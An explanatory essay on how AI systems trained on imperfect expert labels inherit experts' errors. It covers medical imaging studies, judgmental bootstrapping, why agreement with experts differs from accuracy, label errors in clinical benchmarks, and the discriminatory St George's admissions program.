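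A more recent paper, *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026), tests a new network design on six collections of medical images and compares random label errors with errors that depend on the image. With half of the labels wrong at random, the new design classified 89.8% of one collection's tissue images correctly, while the best rival managed 58.0%. That collection has nine kinds of tissue, so the true label was still the most common one for each kind. The researchers also concentrated the errors on ambiguous images, which they consider more realistic for medicine, and they claim no advantage there. They say this is because such errors partly follow the real differences between classes, which the network has to learn.

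Two other experiments tied the errors to groups of patients. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, marked a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They did this for 11 pairings of an image collection with a trait such as age, sex or race, and measured how well a network could identify the trait from the images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores ranged from 0.64 for sex in eye photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

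When the score was below 0.9, the wrong labels did no statistically significant harm. If a network cannot tell men from women, the correct labels for men outweigh the wrong ones for women. When the score was higher, the mislabeled group generally lost accuracy, while the other group was largely unaffected.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained networks to recognize dense breast tissue, using about 192,000 mammograms. On images from one manufacturer's scanners, they changed the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of patients in the lower of the two dense categories. A network can identify the manufacturer perfectly from the image. When the wrong labels affected Fujifilm scanners, which produced 2.7% of the images, the network's sensitivity fell from 92% to 75% on Fujifilm images and by less than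 one point on the other manufacturers' images. When the researchers applied the same errors to a random third of the images, which a network cannot distinguish from the rest, sensitivity on that third fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%.

For these results, Stanley and colleagues used correct labels to choose the cutoff above which the network classifies an image as dense, allowing false alarms on 10% of the non-dense images. This choice of labels mattered most when the errors affected Hologic scanners, the source of 89% of the images. Sensitivity on Hologic images was 90% when the researchers set the cutoff with correct labels, but 52% when they used the corrupted ones. The corrupted labels marked some dense images as non-dense, so the researchers counted a false alarm each time the network correctly identified one, and they had to raise the cutoff to stay at 10%.

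The corrupted labels hid roughly 27% of the dense Hologic images, and with the higher cutoff the network missed 48%. A network trained and tuned on the original labels missed 8.5%. As with the hidden nodules, the network's probabilities still contained most of the information needed to find the dense images, but applying the cutoff discarded it.

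## When a model of the expert outperforms the expert

In the 1,000-case example, a classifier trained only on an expert's labels was right 90% of the time, while the expert was right 76% of the time. Psychologists found the same effect in real experts more than fifty years ago and named it judgmental bootstrapping. They fitted a formula to an expert's past judgments, then used the formula in place of the expert. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.)

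This is the best argument for training on recorded decisions. If experts' recorded decisions differ from what they would conclude on reflection mostly because of random error, an algorithm that averages out the error is already close to their considered judgment.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gave the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who judges from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist seldom learns what happened to the callers, so nobody can fit a formula to the outcomes. Boredom, fatigue and distractions also lead the psychologist to rate the same facts differently at different times. A formula fitted to the ratings would consistently weigh the facts as the psychologist usually does.

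Goldberg tested the idea on cases with known answers. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had also asked 29 clinical psychologists to use the scores to rate each patient from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the questionnaire's 11 scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses in this step.

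The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The formulas modeled on them averaged 0.31, and 25 of the 29 did better than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 21 still did better. The improvement is small, and the "known answers" were other clinicians' diagnoses. But Meehl had chosen a task that should have favored the psychologists, because they believed that the meaning of one scale depended on the others, and a formula that adds up weighted scores ignores such combinations.

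### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation that other psychologists had developed in 1964. It is based on Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which a person judges a fact indirectly, through the cues available. The equation is

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

Here *r* is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the truth. The other terms come from fitting two linear formulas to the same recorded facts, one to predict the truth and one to predict the expert's judgments.

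- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the truth. It measures how well the recorded facts can predict the answer.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the expert's judgments. It is below 1 if the expert is inconsistent or uses something the formula lacks.
- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the expert gives each fact about the right weight.
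- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert has valid knowledge that the second formula misses, such as a caller's tone of voice or a telling combination of two scores.

The equation splits both the truth and the judgments into a part that the formula predicts and a remainder. If the truth and the judgments each have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − *R*ₑ²) and √(1 − *R*ₛ²). Neither remainder correlates with anything a linear formula can compute from the recorded facts, so the overall correlation is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the match between the predicted parts, and the second comes from the match between the remainders.

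A model of the expert keeps the predicted part of the judgments and drops the rest, so its correlation with the truth is *G* × *R*ₑ. Dropping the rest raises the correlation because it is no longer multiplied by *R*ₛ, but also removes whatever *C* contributed.

Suppose *G* is 0.8, *R*ₑ is 0.7 and *R*ₛ is 0.75. The model scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If *C* is zero, the expert scores 0.56 × 0.75 = 0.42. The product of the two square roots is about 0.47, so the expert matches the model when *C* reaches about 0.3.

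For the typical psychologist in Goldberg's data, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. Applying their own formula inconsistently lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07. Knowledge that the formula did not capture raised it by almost 0.05, which was not enough to make up for the inconsistency.

A neural network can learn the combinations of facts that a linear formula misses, so it should lose less than these formulas did.

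### Results across many tasks

The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled almost 320,000 judgments from 259 tasks in 78 papers. On average, people's judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth, while models of those people correlated 0.64. The models did better for every type of task and judge in the comparison. The final version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

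Most of the tasks were laboratory experiments in which participants saw only the cues, often just two or three. This favors the model, because these participants had no private information. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed *C* was zero when a paper did not report it, and many of the experimental papers did not.

Their averages suggest a much smaller gap between model and person for experts. Experts had a *C* of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. Putting each group's averages into the equation gives about 0.67 for a model of a novice and 0.54 for the novice, but 0.50 for a model of an expert and 0.48 for the expert. These figures are rough because applying the equation to averages need not give the average result. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that models beat people overall, but found no clear evidence that the judge's expertise made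 a difference. The models did better in studies with an objective measure of success.

Formulas have also beaten experts in graduate admissions. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes a university department where the admissions committee's average rating of students correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. A linear model explained four times as much of the variation, which implies a correlation of about 0.38. This is evidence for formulas over committees in general, not for formulas fitted to a committee's own ratings.

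### Learning from many experts at once

Another way to remove random error is to average several experts' judgments of the same case. In Goldberg's data, the average rating of all 29 psychologists scored 0.35, better than the typical psychologist's formula. A formula fitted to the average rating scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, so the formula could remove little more, and it still left out the psychologists' shared knowledge of combinations. However, averaging requires all 29 psychologists to rate every patient.

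A model trained on many people's decisions can get some of the same benefit without asking them all about each new case. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with chess. The researchers trained programs to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a set limit. The programs were never given the rules or shown the board. The program trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 each reached a rating of about 1,500 in 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

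The programs surpassed their players only when they chose the move they predicted as most likely. A program that instead chooses at random, in proportion to its predicted probabilities, reproduces the average of its players, which can't exceed the best of them. Suppose 60% of players find the right move in some position and the rest make various blunders. A program that chooses in proportion finds the right move 60% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely move finds it every time. The same mechanism raised the miss rate for the hidden nodules from 60% to 100%, because most of their labels were wrong.

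The program trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its players' moves were too similar, since in common positions they varied less than those of the weaker groups. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but more than slips separates a 1,500 player from a 2,000 player. The researchers describe the effect as the removal of errors and do not claim that the programs found ideas beyond human players.

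Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts and simulated experts. They trained a small language model on text from 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was still the most common. This can't happen with a yes-or-no label, because all the experts who are wrong give the same answer.

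If people share a misconception, the most common answer is wrong. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still learn the right answer if people write mostly about what they know. Of two experts, the one more likely to comment on a question must also tend to be more likely to answer it correctly. A hospital's archive would meet this condition if the specialists best at reading difficult X-rays also read most of them.

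### Testing for private information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether experts have useful private information. Suppose two patients match on every recorded fact, a physician admits one and sends the other home, and only one turns out to need the hospital. If the physician has no useful private information, they are as likely to have admitted the wrong patient as the right one. The test checks, across many matched pairs, whether swapping the two decisions would usually make the results worse.

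The researchers applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

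Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the decisions would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. In the others it would have made no difference, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the physicians had no information beyond the nine facts, the split should have been roughly even, and random swapping would do as well as the physicians less than once in 1,000 tries. The physicians might have considered whether the patient took blood thinners, which is not part of the score. Some of their extra information may be missing only from the nine facts, and a fuller record could include it.

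Yet the score was more accurate than the physicians. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% needed it, and their decisions were correct 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and included 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the physicians' 99%. Raising the cutoff to 7 increased accuracy to 79% but missed 27% of the patients who needed admission, which would be unacceptable in practice. The score was designed to predict outcomes, not to imitate physicians, but an algorithm of either kind that has only those nine facts cannot use anything else the physicians knew.

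In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) measured how much this knowledge improved predictions. They sorted the patients into seven risk groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. Within groups, physicians' decisions still helped predict who would need admission. But adding those decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

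The physicians' knowledge was more useful when the researchers consulted it selectively. One policy left the decision to physicians for a single group of patients and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 54% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with the physicians' 77%. It caught 97.4% of those who did, short of the 99% standard in clinical guidelines.

Experts can also add something when they have the same information as the algorithm. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms trained on the CheXpert collection. Across 500 X-rays, the two groups were about equally good at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays. Among these patients, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of those without a collapse,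 although they also missed between 7% and 27% of those with one. The study treated the majority view of five other radiologists as correct, so the result may partly reflect habits that radiologists share.

### Errors that experts share

A model of the expert keeps the expert's systematic errors, such as giving a fact too much weight. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a formula fitted to several judges will reproduce any misconceptions they share. In the lens model equation, these misconceptions lower *G*, which limits the accuracy of both the expert and the model.

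The size of this problem is the difference between the score of a model of the expert and *R*ₑ, the score of the best linear formula fitted to the truth.

| | Expert | Model of the expert | Best linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (*C* = 0) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Goldberg | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

In Goldberg's data, modeling the psychologists gained 0.03 but left the model 0.15 below the best formula. That formula had a slight advantage because Goldberg fitted and tested it on the same patients. But a formula that only added and subtracted five of the scales scored 0.44, so most of the gap was real. The psychologists' main weakness was how they weighed the scales, and modeling them did not correct it.

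Goldberg recommended models of experts only for situations where nobody knows the outcomes. In those situations it is also hard to know which expert to model. The 29 psychologists' formulas ranged in accuracy from 0.16 to 0.43, and how closely a psychologist's ratings followed their own formula was unrelated to how accurate the psychologist was.

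## Why agreement with experts is not accuracy

Goldberg could score the psychologists and their formulas only because Meehl had collected a diagnosis for every patient. Developers often have no such record, so they report how often a system's answers match expert labels. That rate is the system's agreement with the experts, and it can be higher or lower than the system's accuracy, which is how often its answers match the ground truth.

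For yes-or-no questions, let *a* be the accuracy of the system, *e* the accuracy of the expert labels, and *g* the agreement between the two. The system agrees with a label when both are right. It also agrees when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the errors are independent, so that the system is no more likely to err on cases the expert got wrong, then

*g* = *ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*).

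Suppose the labels are 90% accurate. A system with 95% accuracy agrees with 86% of them (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10), and a perfect system agrees with 90%. Agreement understates the accuracy of both systems but ranks them correctly. The more accurate system always has the higher agreement when errors are independent and the labels are right more than half the time. A developer who knows the labels' accuracy, *e*, can also calculate a system's accuracy from its agreement rate, *g*, as (*g* + *e* − 1)/(2*e* − 1).

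Independence is a poor assumption for a system trained on decisions by the same kind of expert, because training tends to reproduce systematic errors. To drop the assumption, let *s* be the share of cases on which the system and the label are both wrong. The system is right when it agrees with a correct label, which happens in a share *g* − *s* of cases, and when it disagrees with a wrong one, which happens in a share 1 − *e* − *s*. Adding these gives

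*a* = *g* + (1 − *e*) − 2*s*.

A developer can measure *g* and may have an estimate of *e*, but *s* is unknown without the ground truth. It cannot be larger than the share of wrong labels or the share of agreements. It also cannot be smaller than *g* − *e*, because a system that agrees with more labels than are correct must be repeating some wrong ones. These limits confine the accuracy to the range

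|*g* + *e* − 1| ≤ *a* ≤ 1 − |*g* − *e*|.

If the labels are 90% accurate and a system agrees with 90% of them, its accuracy is somewhere between 80% and 100%. It is 100% if the system corrects every wrong label and agrees with the rest, and 80% if it repeats every wrong label and makes errors of its own on another 10% of cases.

Higher agreement can even lower the maximum possible accuracy. A system that agrees with 98% of the same labels is at most 92% accurate, because it must have repeated most of the experts' errors.

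### When a test favors the worse system

In the earlier 1,000-case example, an expert mislabels a random fifth of the 900 ordinary cases and misses 60 of the 100 nodules behind the heart. The classifier trained on this expert's labels gets every ordinary case right and misses all 100 nodules. Suppose its developer tests it on new cases of the same kind, labeled by the same expert. The table compares the classifier with a perfect classifier and with a second expert who has the same error rates as the first.

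| | Matches on 900 ordinary cases | Matches on 100 hidden nodules | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the labels | 720 | 60 | 78% | 90% |
| Perfect classifier | 720 | 40 | 76% | 100% |
| Second expert | 612 | 52 | 66% | 76% |

The perfect classifier reports all 100 nodules but agrees with the expert's labels on only 40 of them. The flawed classifier reports none, so it agrees with the labels on the 60 that the expert missed. A developer who chooses by agreement will therefore pick the flawed classifier, and a larger test set would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

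The test also makes the classifier look too good compared with people. On the hidden nodules, the classifier agrees with 60% of the labels and the second expert agrees with 52%, although the second expert finds 40 of the nodules and the classifier finds none. The second expert scores lower because two people who err at random often err on different patients.

In this example, the classifier agrees with 78% of the labels, but only 76% of the labels are correct. This is a warning sign because independent errors could not produce that result. The formula that assumes them would give an impossible accuracy of 104%. But the developer has to know how accurate the labels are to notice the problem, and a system can share many errors with the experts and still agree with them at a rate below *e*.

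### Correcting for an imperfect reference standard

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before modern AI, when they judged a new diagnostic test against an older one that was also fallible. One solution is a latent class method, which treats each patient's true condition as unknown and estimates the error rates of both tests from the pattern of their results.

Hui and Walter published a well-known version in 1980. It uses two tests and two groups of patients, with the disease more common in one group than in the other. The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of each group that has the disease. Each patient has one of four combinations of test results. The shares of a group's patients with each combination must add up to 1, so each group supplies three independent numbers. The two groups together give six equations for the six unknowns.

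The method assumes that each test works equally well in both groups. It also assumes that the tests err independently among patients with the disease and among patients without it. This second assumption is likely to fail if one test is an expert and the other is a classifier trained on that expert's labels.

Suppose 20% of patients at one hospital and 60% at another have the disease, and half of the diseased patients at each have a nodule behind the heart. The expert and the classifier make the same errors as before, so the expert detects 60% of the disease and the classifier detects 50%. Hui and Walter's equations overestimate these detection rates as 80% and 75%. They also underestimate the disease rates as 13% and 40%, because many of the patients whom both missed are treated as healthy. The solution fits the data exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data.

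Statisticians have developed versions that allow for shared errors. These need either more tests or an assumption about how strongly the errors are related. The answer can depend heavily on that assumption.

### Five radiology tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied how the radiology department of a large American hospital, which they call Urbanside, judged AI tools from January to November 2019. They sat in on 31 meetings about the tools and conducted 22 interviews. The 23 managers in the study were radiologists, most of whom still read images daily or weekly.

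The managers evaluated five tools in full during those 11 months. They began with the published scores, most of which were the "area under the curve", or AUC. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a tool scores 1 if it ranks every image labeled as diseased above every image labeled as healthy. The brain-tumor tool's score measured how closely its outlines overlapped the experts' outlines.

| Tool | Published score | Developers' reference standard | Reference standard in the hospital's pilot |
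|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-tumor outlines on MRI | 0.79 to 0.91 for three tumor regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two pediatric radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 for 14 diseases | Four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
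| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |

The managers also looked into who had supplied the labels. One said she would trust the bone-age tool more if experienced pediatric radiologists, rather than college students, had labeled its images. Once the managers were satisfied with the claims, they ran pilot studies on the hospital's own images.

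All five tools disappointed the managers. When they saw the brain-tumor tool's outlines on a screen, one said, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it." The article reports the managers' reactions but not the tools' scores in the pilots, so it is hard to tell how far each tool fell short.

To find out why, the managers compared the tools' methods with their own. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images and had no other information about the patient. The managers also learned that, in their study of the mammogram tool, the developers had withheld patients' earlier mammograms from the radiologists so that they and the software would have the same information. One manager called this "not even close to real practice", and Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists consider it malpractice to ignore earlier images.

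According to the article, these radiologists labeled the ground truth, but it also lists biopsy results as this tool's ground truth. If the labels came from biopsies, withholding the earlier images would have lowered the radiologists' scores without changing the labels. The developers had reported that the tool beat radiologists by 0.11, and some of that lead may have come from denying the radiologists information they normally use.

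Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is knowledge that an expert can state, such as the conclusion that a lump is malignant. Know-how is the practical skill behind the conclusion, such as comparing images over time, weighing the patient's history and asking a colleague about a doubtful case. Expert labels contain only the know-what. Radiologists rely on know-how because they often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. A patient who doesn't come back may have responded to the treatment, recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or become worse and gone elsewhere.

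The managers then began to doubt the labels they had made for the pilots. They put the neuroradiologist's tumor outline on the screen, saw patchy areas in the middle, and disagreed about how they would have outlined the tumor. One manager asked, "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?" Neuroradiology has several accepted methods for outlining a tumor, and they give different results.

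Even so, the hospital continued with three of the tools. The managers thought their current way of measuring brain tumors was so poor that almost anything would improve on it, and they also hoped to assess bone age better. The triage tool only changed the order in which radiologists read chest X-rays, so the managers could tolerate false alarms as long as it did not miss urgent cases. The future of the two breast tools was less clear. The managers could not tell what benefit would justify the risk of errors, and the ultrasound tool seemed to slow radiologists down because they had to draw a box around each lump.

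The study is good evidence that published scores can mislead buyers, but weaker evidence that expert labels caused the problem, because developers had tested both breast tools against biopsies or follow-up and these tools also disappointed. The pilots also relied mostly on the opinions of one or two local radiologists, so a poor result could mean that the tool, the radiologists, or both were wrong. If a radiologist is right 85% of the time and a tool agrees with 75% of that radiologist's answers, the tool's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Some failures, such as marking the scalp as part of a brain tumor, were obvious without any reference standard.

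The tools may also have done badly because the hospital's patients and scanners differed from the developers'. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, measured this effect by training seven types of neural network on four public collections of chest X-rays. One network trained on CheXpert had an average AUC of 0.85 on other CheXpert images but only 0.56 on images from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection. The same software had labeled the reports in both collections, so a difference in labeling rules does not explain the drop. A separate network identified which of the four collections an image came from with almost perfect accuracy.

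### Errors in public test sets

Rafferty and Rajan also asked two radiologists whether they agreed with the labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Each radiologist looked at 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. They agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels. They agreed most often with "no finding", at 75% to 85%, and less than half the time with pneumonia, collapsed lung and lung cancer.

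Most of the disputed labels were errors by the software that had extracted them from the original radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan checked the labels against those reports. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist had rejected the label on 70 images, and the report supported the rejection in 64 of those cases. The software often misread negative statements. One report concluded that nothing suggested pneumonia, and the software labeled the X-ray "pneumonia". A test based on such labels does not even measure agreement with what the original radiologist wrote.

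These figures do not give the error rate of the whole collections, because the sample had equal numbers of each label, so rare and unreliable labels counted for more than they do in the full data. Rafferty and Rajan also treated the collections' "lung lesion" label as "lung cancer", and a radiologist could reasonably reject "lung cancer" for a harmless nodule. The two radiologists disagreed with each other about the label on roughly 20% of the images.

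Errors on this scale can still make a test meaningless for some diseases. One of the radiologists accepted 40% of the "pneumonia" labels in the MIMIC-CXR sample. If that radiologist was right, a system that answers "pneumonia" on 90% of those images is correct on at most half of the images. Its measured sensitivity on a standard test would still be 90%.

Wrong labels can also make a system look worse than it is. MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as CURB-65 for the severity of pneumonia. For labels, it uses scores that scripts calculated from facts GPT-4 (an OpenAI model) extracted from the notes, not answers from physicians.

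Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the 1,047 test questions of a clinical benchmark in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. Five copies of a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked out each answer without seeing the original label. The researchers generally kept an answer if at least four copies agreed on it, which left 887 questions. On 286 of these, or 27% of the whole test set, either the new answer differed from the original by more than 5% or the copies found that the notes did not allow a calculation. In one case, GPT-4 appeared to have confused hemoglobin with albumin. In another, a script counted part of a coma score twice.

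Three physicians then answered 50 of the questions, one physician per question. The new labels matched the physicians' answers on 37 questions, and the original labels matched on 10. Ye and colleagues had chosen these questions from those where the two sets of labels differed most, so the original labels are much better overall than their 10 matches out of 50 suggest.

The label errors hid much of the ability of recent models. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions with the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the new ones. A program that matched every new label would have scored only about 68% on the original labels, so the models had almost no room to improve on the original test.

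Shared errors rarely help a system on this benchmark, because most of the answers are numbers and two wrong numbers seldom match. But the new scores may be somewhat too high, because the new labels also came from a language model, and the models under test may misread a note or a scoring rule in the same way it did. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the five copies of Gemini could all make the same mistake, which a majority vote would not catch.

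Bad labels also affected training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one on the original labels and one on the new ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the first copy was right 38% of the time and the second 52%.

### What agreement with clinicians leaves open

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer questions about health. Clinicians wrote the criteria for a good answer, and a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets them. OpenAI compared this grader's decisions with clinicians' decisions and concluded that the grader had reached "clinician-level agreement".

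Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined what this implies about the grader's accuracy, using the 5,105 cases in which the criterion was that an answer contained no factual errors. Two clinicians and GPT-4.1 had each judged whether the answer met this criterion.

| GPT-4.1's decision | Both clinicians said yes | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
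| No | 221 | 208 | 205 |

GPT-4.1 matched a clinician's decision 79% of the time, and the two clinicians matched each other 75% of the time. Whenever the clinicians disagreed, one of them was wrong, so their average accuracy was at most 88%.

The counts are much weaker evidence of how accurate GPT-4.1 was. All three agreed on 3,380 cases, or 66%. If they were right in all of those cases and GPT-4.1 was wrong in every other case, its accuracy would be 66% and the clinicians' would be 88%. The table would be the same if GPT-4.1 had been right in every case, but the clinicians' accuracy would then be 79%.

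Neither extreme is plausible, since GPT-4.1 was probably right in some disputes and wrong in others. But the possible range is even wider than 66% to 100%, because all three could be wrong about the same answer, for example if the clinicians and the model had all learned from the same outdated advice. Checking a sample of the answers against medical evidence would reveal such errors, but gathering more opinions of the same kind would not.

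Kaul and Khurshid object to using clinicians' opinions in place of evidence about whether treatments work, though they accept that clinicians are the right judges of some qualities, such as empathy. They examined 789 published evaluations of language models that involved treatment planning, and in 702 of them the ground truth did not come from patient outcomes.

They also question whether clinicians who write test criteria are expressing their own judgment. In HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark for questions from medical professionals, about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies of medical practice have found doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Clinicians may defer to official documents when they grade an abstract case and use more of their own judgment with a patient. But the comparison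 is loose, because the two figures cover different decisions and some departures from guidelines are mistakes.

The documents are fallible too. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a multiple-choice question about a real patient whose repeated pancreatitis stopped after she took ivacaftor, a drug approved for cystic fibrosis. They then copied an existing benchmark's automatic checks, which compare answers with the drug's official label. The checks accepted "ineffective" as correct, which was wrong for this patient, although her recovery is only weak evidence that the drug works in general. Drug labels describe approved uses and contain little about others, yet in some fields 30% to 80% of prescriptions are for unapproved uses.

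### What regulators ask for

Regulators generally accept that a perfect reference standard may not exist. In their joint principles of good machine learning practice, American and British regulators ask developers to use the best available methods to establish a reference standard and to understand its limitations. This allows expert labels when nothing better is available.

Makers of diagnostic software often run a reader study, which compares how well clinicians read images with and without the software. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists a good reference standard and the number of experts who provide it among the things that matter in such a study. If those experts share a systematic error with the software, clinicians who adopt the error from the software will agree with the experts more often,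 so a harmful effect can look like a benefit in the study's results.

The FDA's more detailed advice, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It covers what makers should submit to market an AI device, with chapters on managing data and validating performance. Its recommendations will not be binding even in final form, and makers may use another approach that meets the legal requirements. Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (October 2026) that the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months included finishing this guidance and drafting separate advice on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) had asked for public comments on generative AI devices, including on how to evaluate them before they reach the market.

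## Copied decisions in admissions, visas and essay marking

A patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, even if nobody can establish which, but whether an applicant deserves an interview or an essay deserves a top mark is at least partly a matter of judgment. Developers who automate such judgments therefore often have little to copy except past decisions. A London medical school, Canada's immigration department and an American testing company all built programs this way. Critics have called all three unfair, but the medical school is the only case where copying clearly caused the harm.

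### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's received roughly 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of applicants and offered places to about 70% of those, so most rejections happened before anyone met the applicant. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, studied how he and his colleagues chose whom to interview and wrote a program to imitate them. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

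*A Blot on the Profession*, a March 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, says Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, it had a "90-95% correlation" with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* instead gives 90-95% as the share of cases on which the program and the panel agreed. If the figure measures agreement, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected everyone would have agreed with the panel about 75% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

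The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. On its scale, where higher scores were worse, a non-European name could add 15 points and being a woman added three on average, according to IEEE Spectrum's account of the official inquiry. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, saw the effect in 1986 when he found an administrator, William Evans, using the program. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that he asked Evans to change the details of the applicant on the screen. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and would get an interview, but scored 37 as a non-white woman and would be rejected. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined.

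Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school. The school offered places to three people it had rejected. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard's *St George's Medical School*, 1988).

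Copying the assessors' decisions caused this harm. The program removed their inconsistencies, as a model of the expert usually does, but kept the bias they shared. Franglen's test could not have revealed that bias, and it would have counted against a fairer program. With a fixed number of interviews, a fair program would have interviewed those 60 applicants in place of 60 others. That would have changed 120 decisions in 2,000, so the fair program's agreement with the biased panel could have been up to six percentage points lower.

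The assessors' considered judgment is less clear. Some may not have noticed that they marked down foreign names and might have been ashamed to learn it, but others knew. Collier writes that colleagues accused him of exposing the school to an influx of poor-quality students from ethnic minorities. Anyone who believed that would have made the same decisions after rest and reflection, so a program that perfectly reproduced their considered judgment would also have discriminated.

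Rejected applicants had no way to find out what the program was doing, but several people had the chance to stop it. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. A senior committee also reviewed the program and let it continue. According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen had assured the committee that the rules on names and birthplaces came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The commission criticized both the staff who knew what was in the program and did not report it and those who had never asked.

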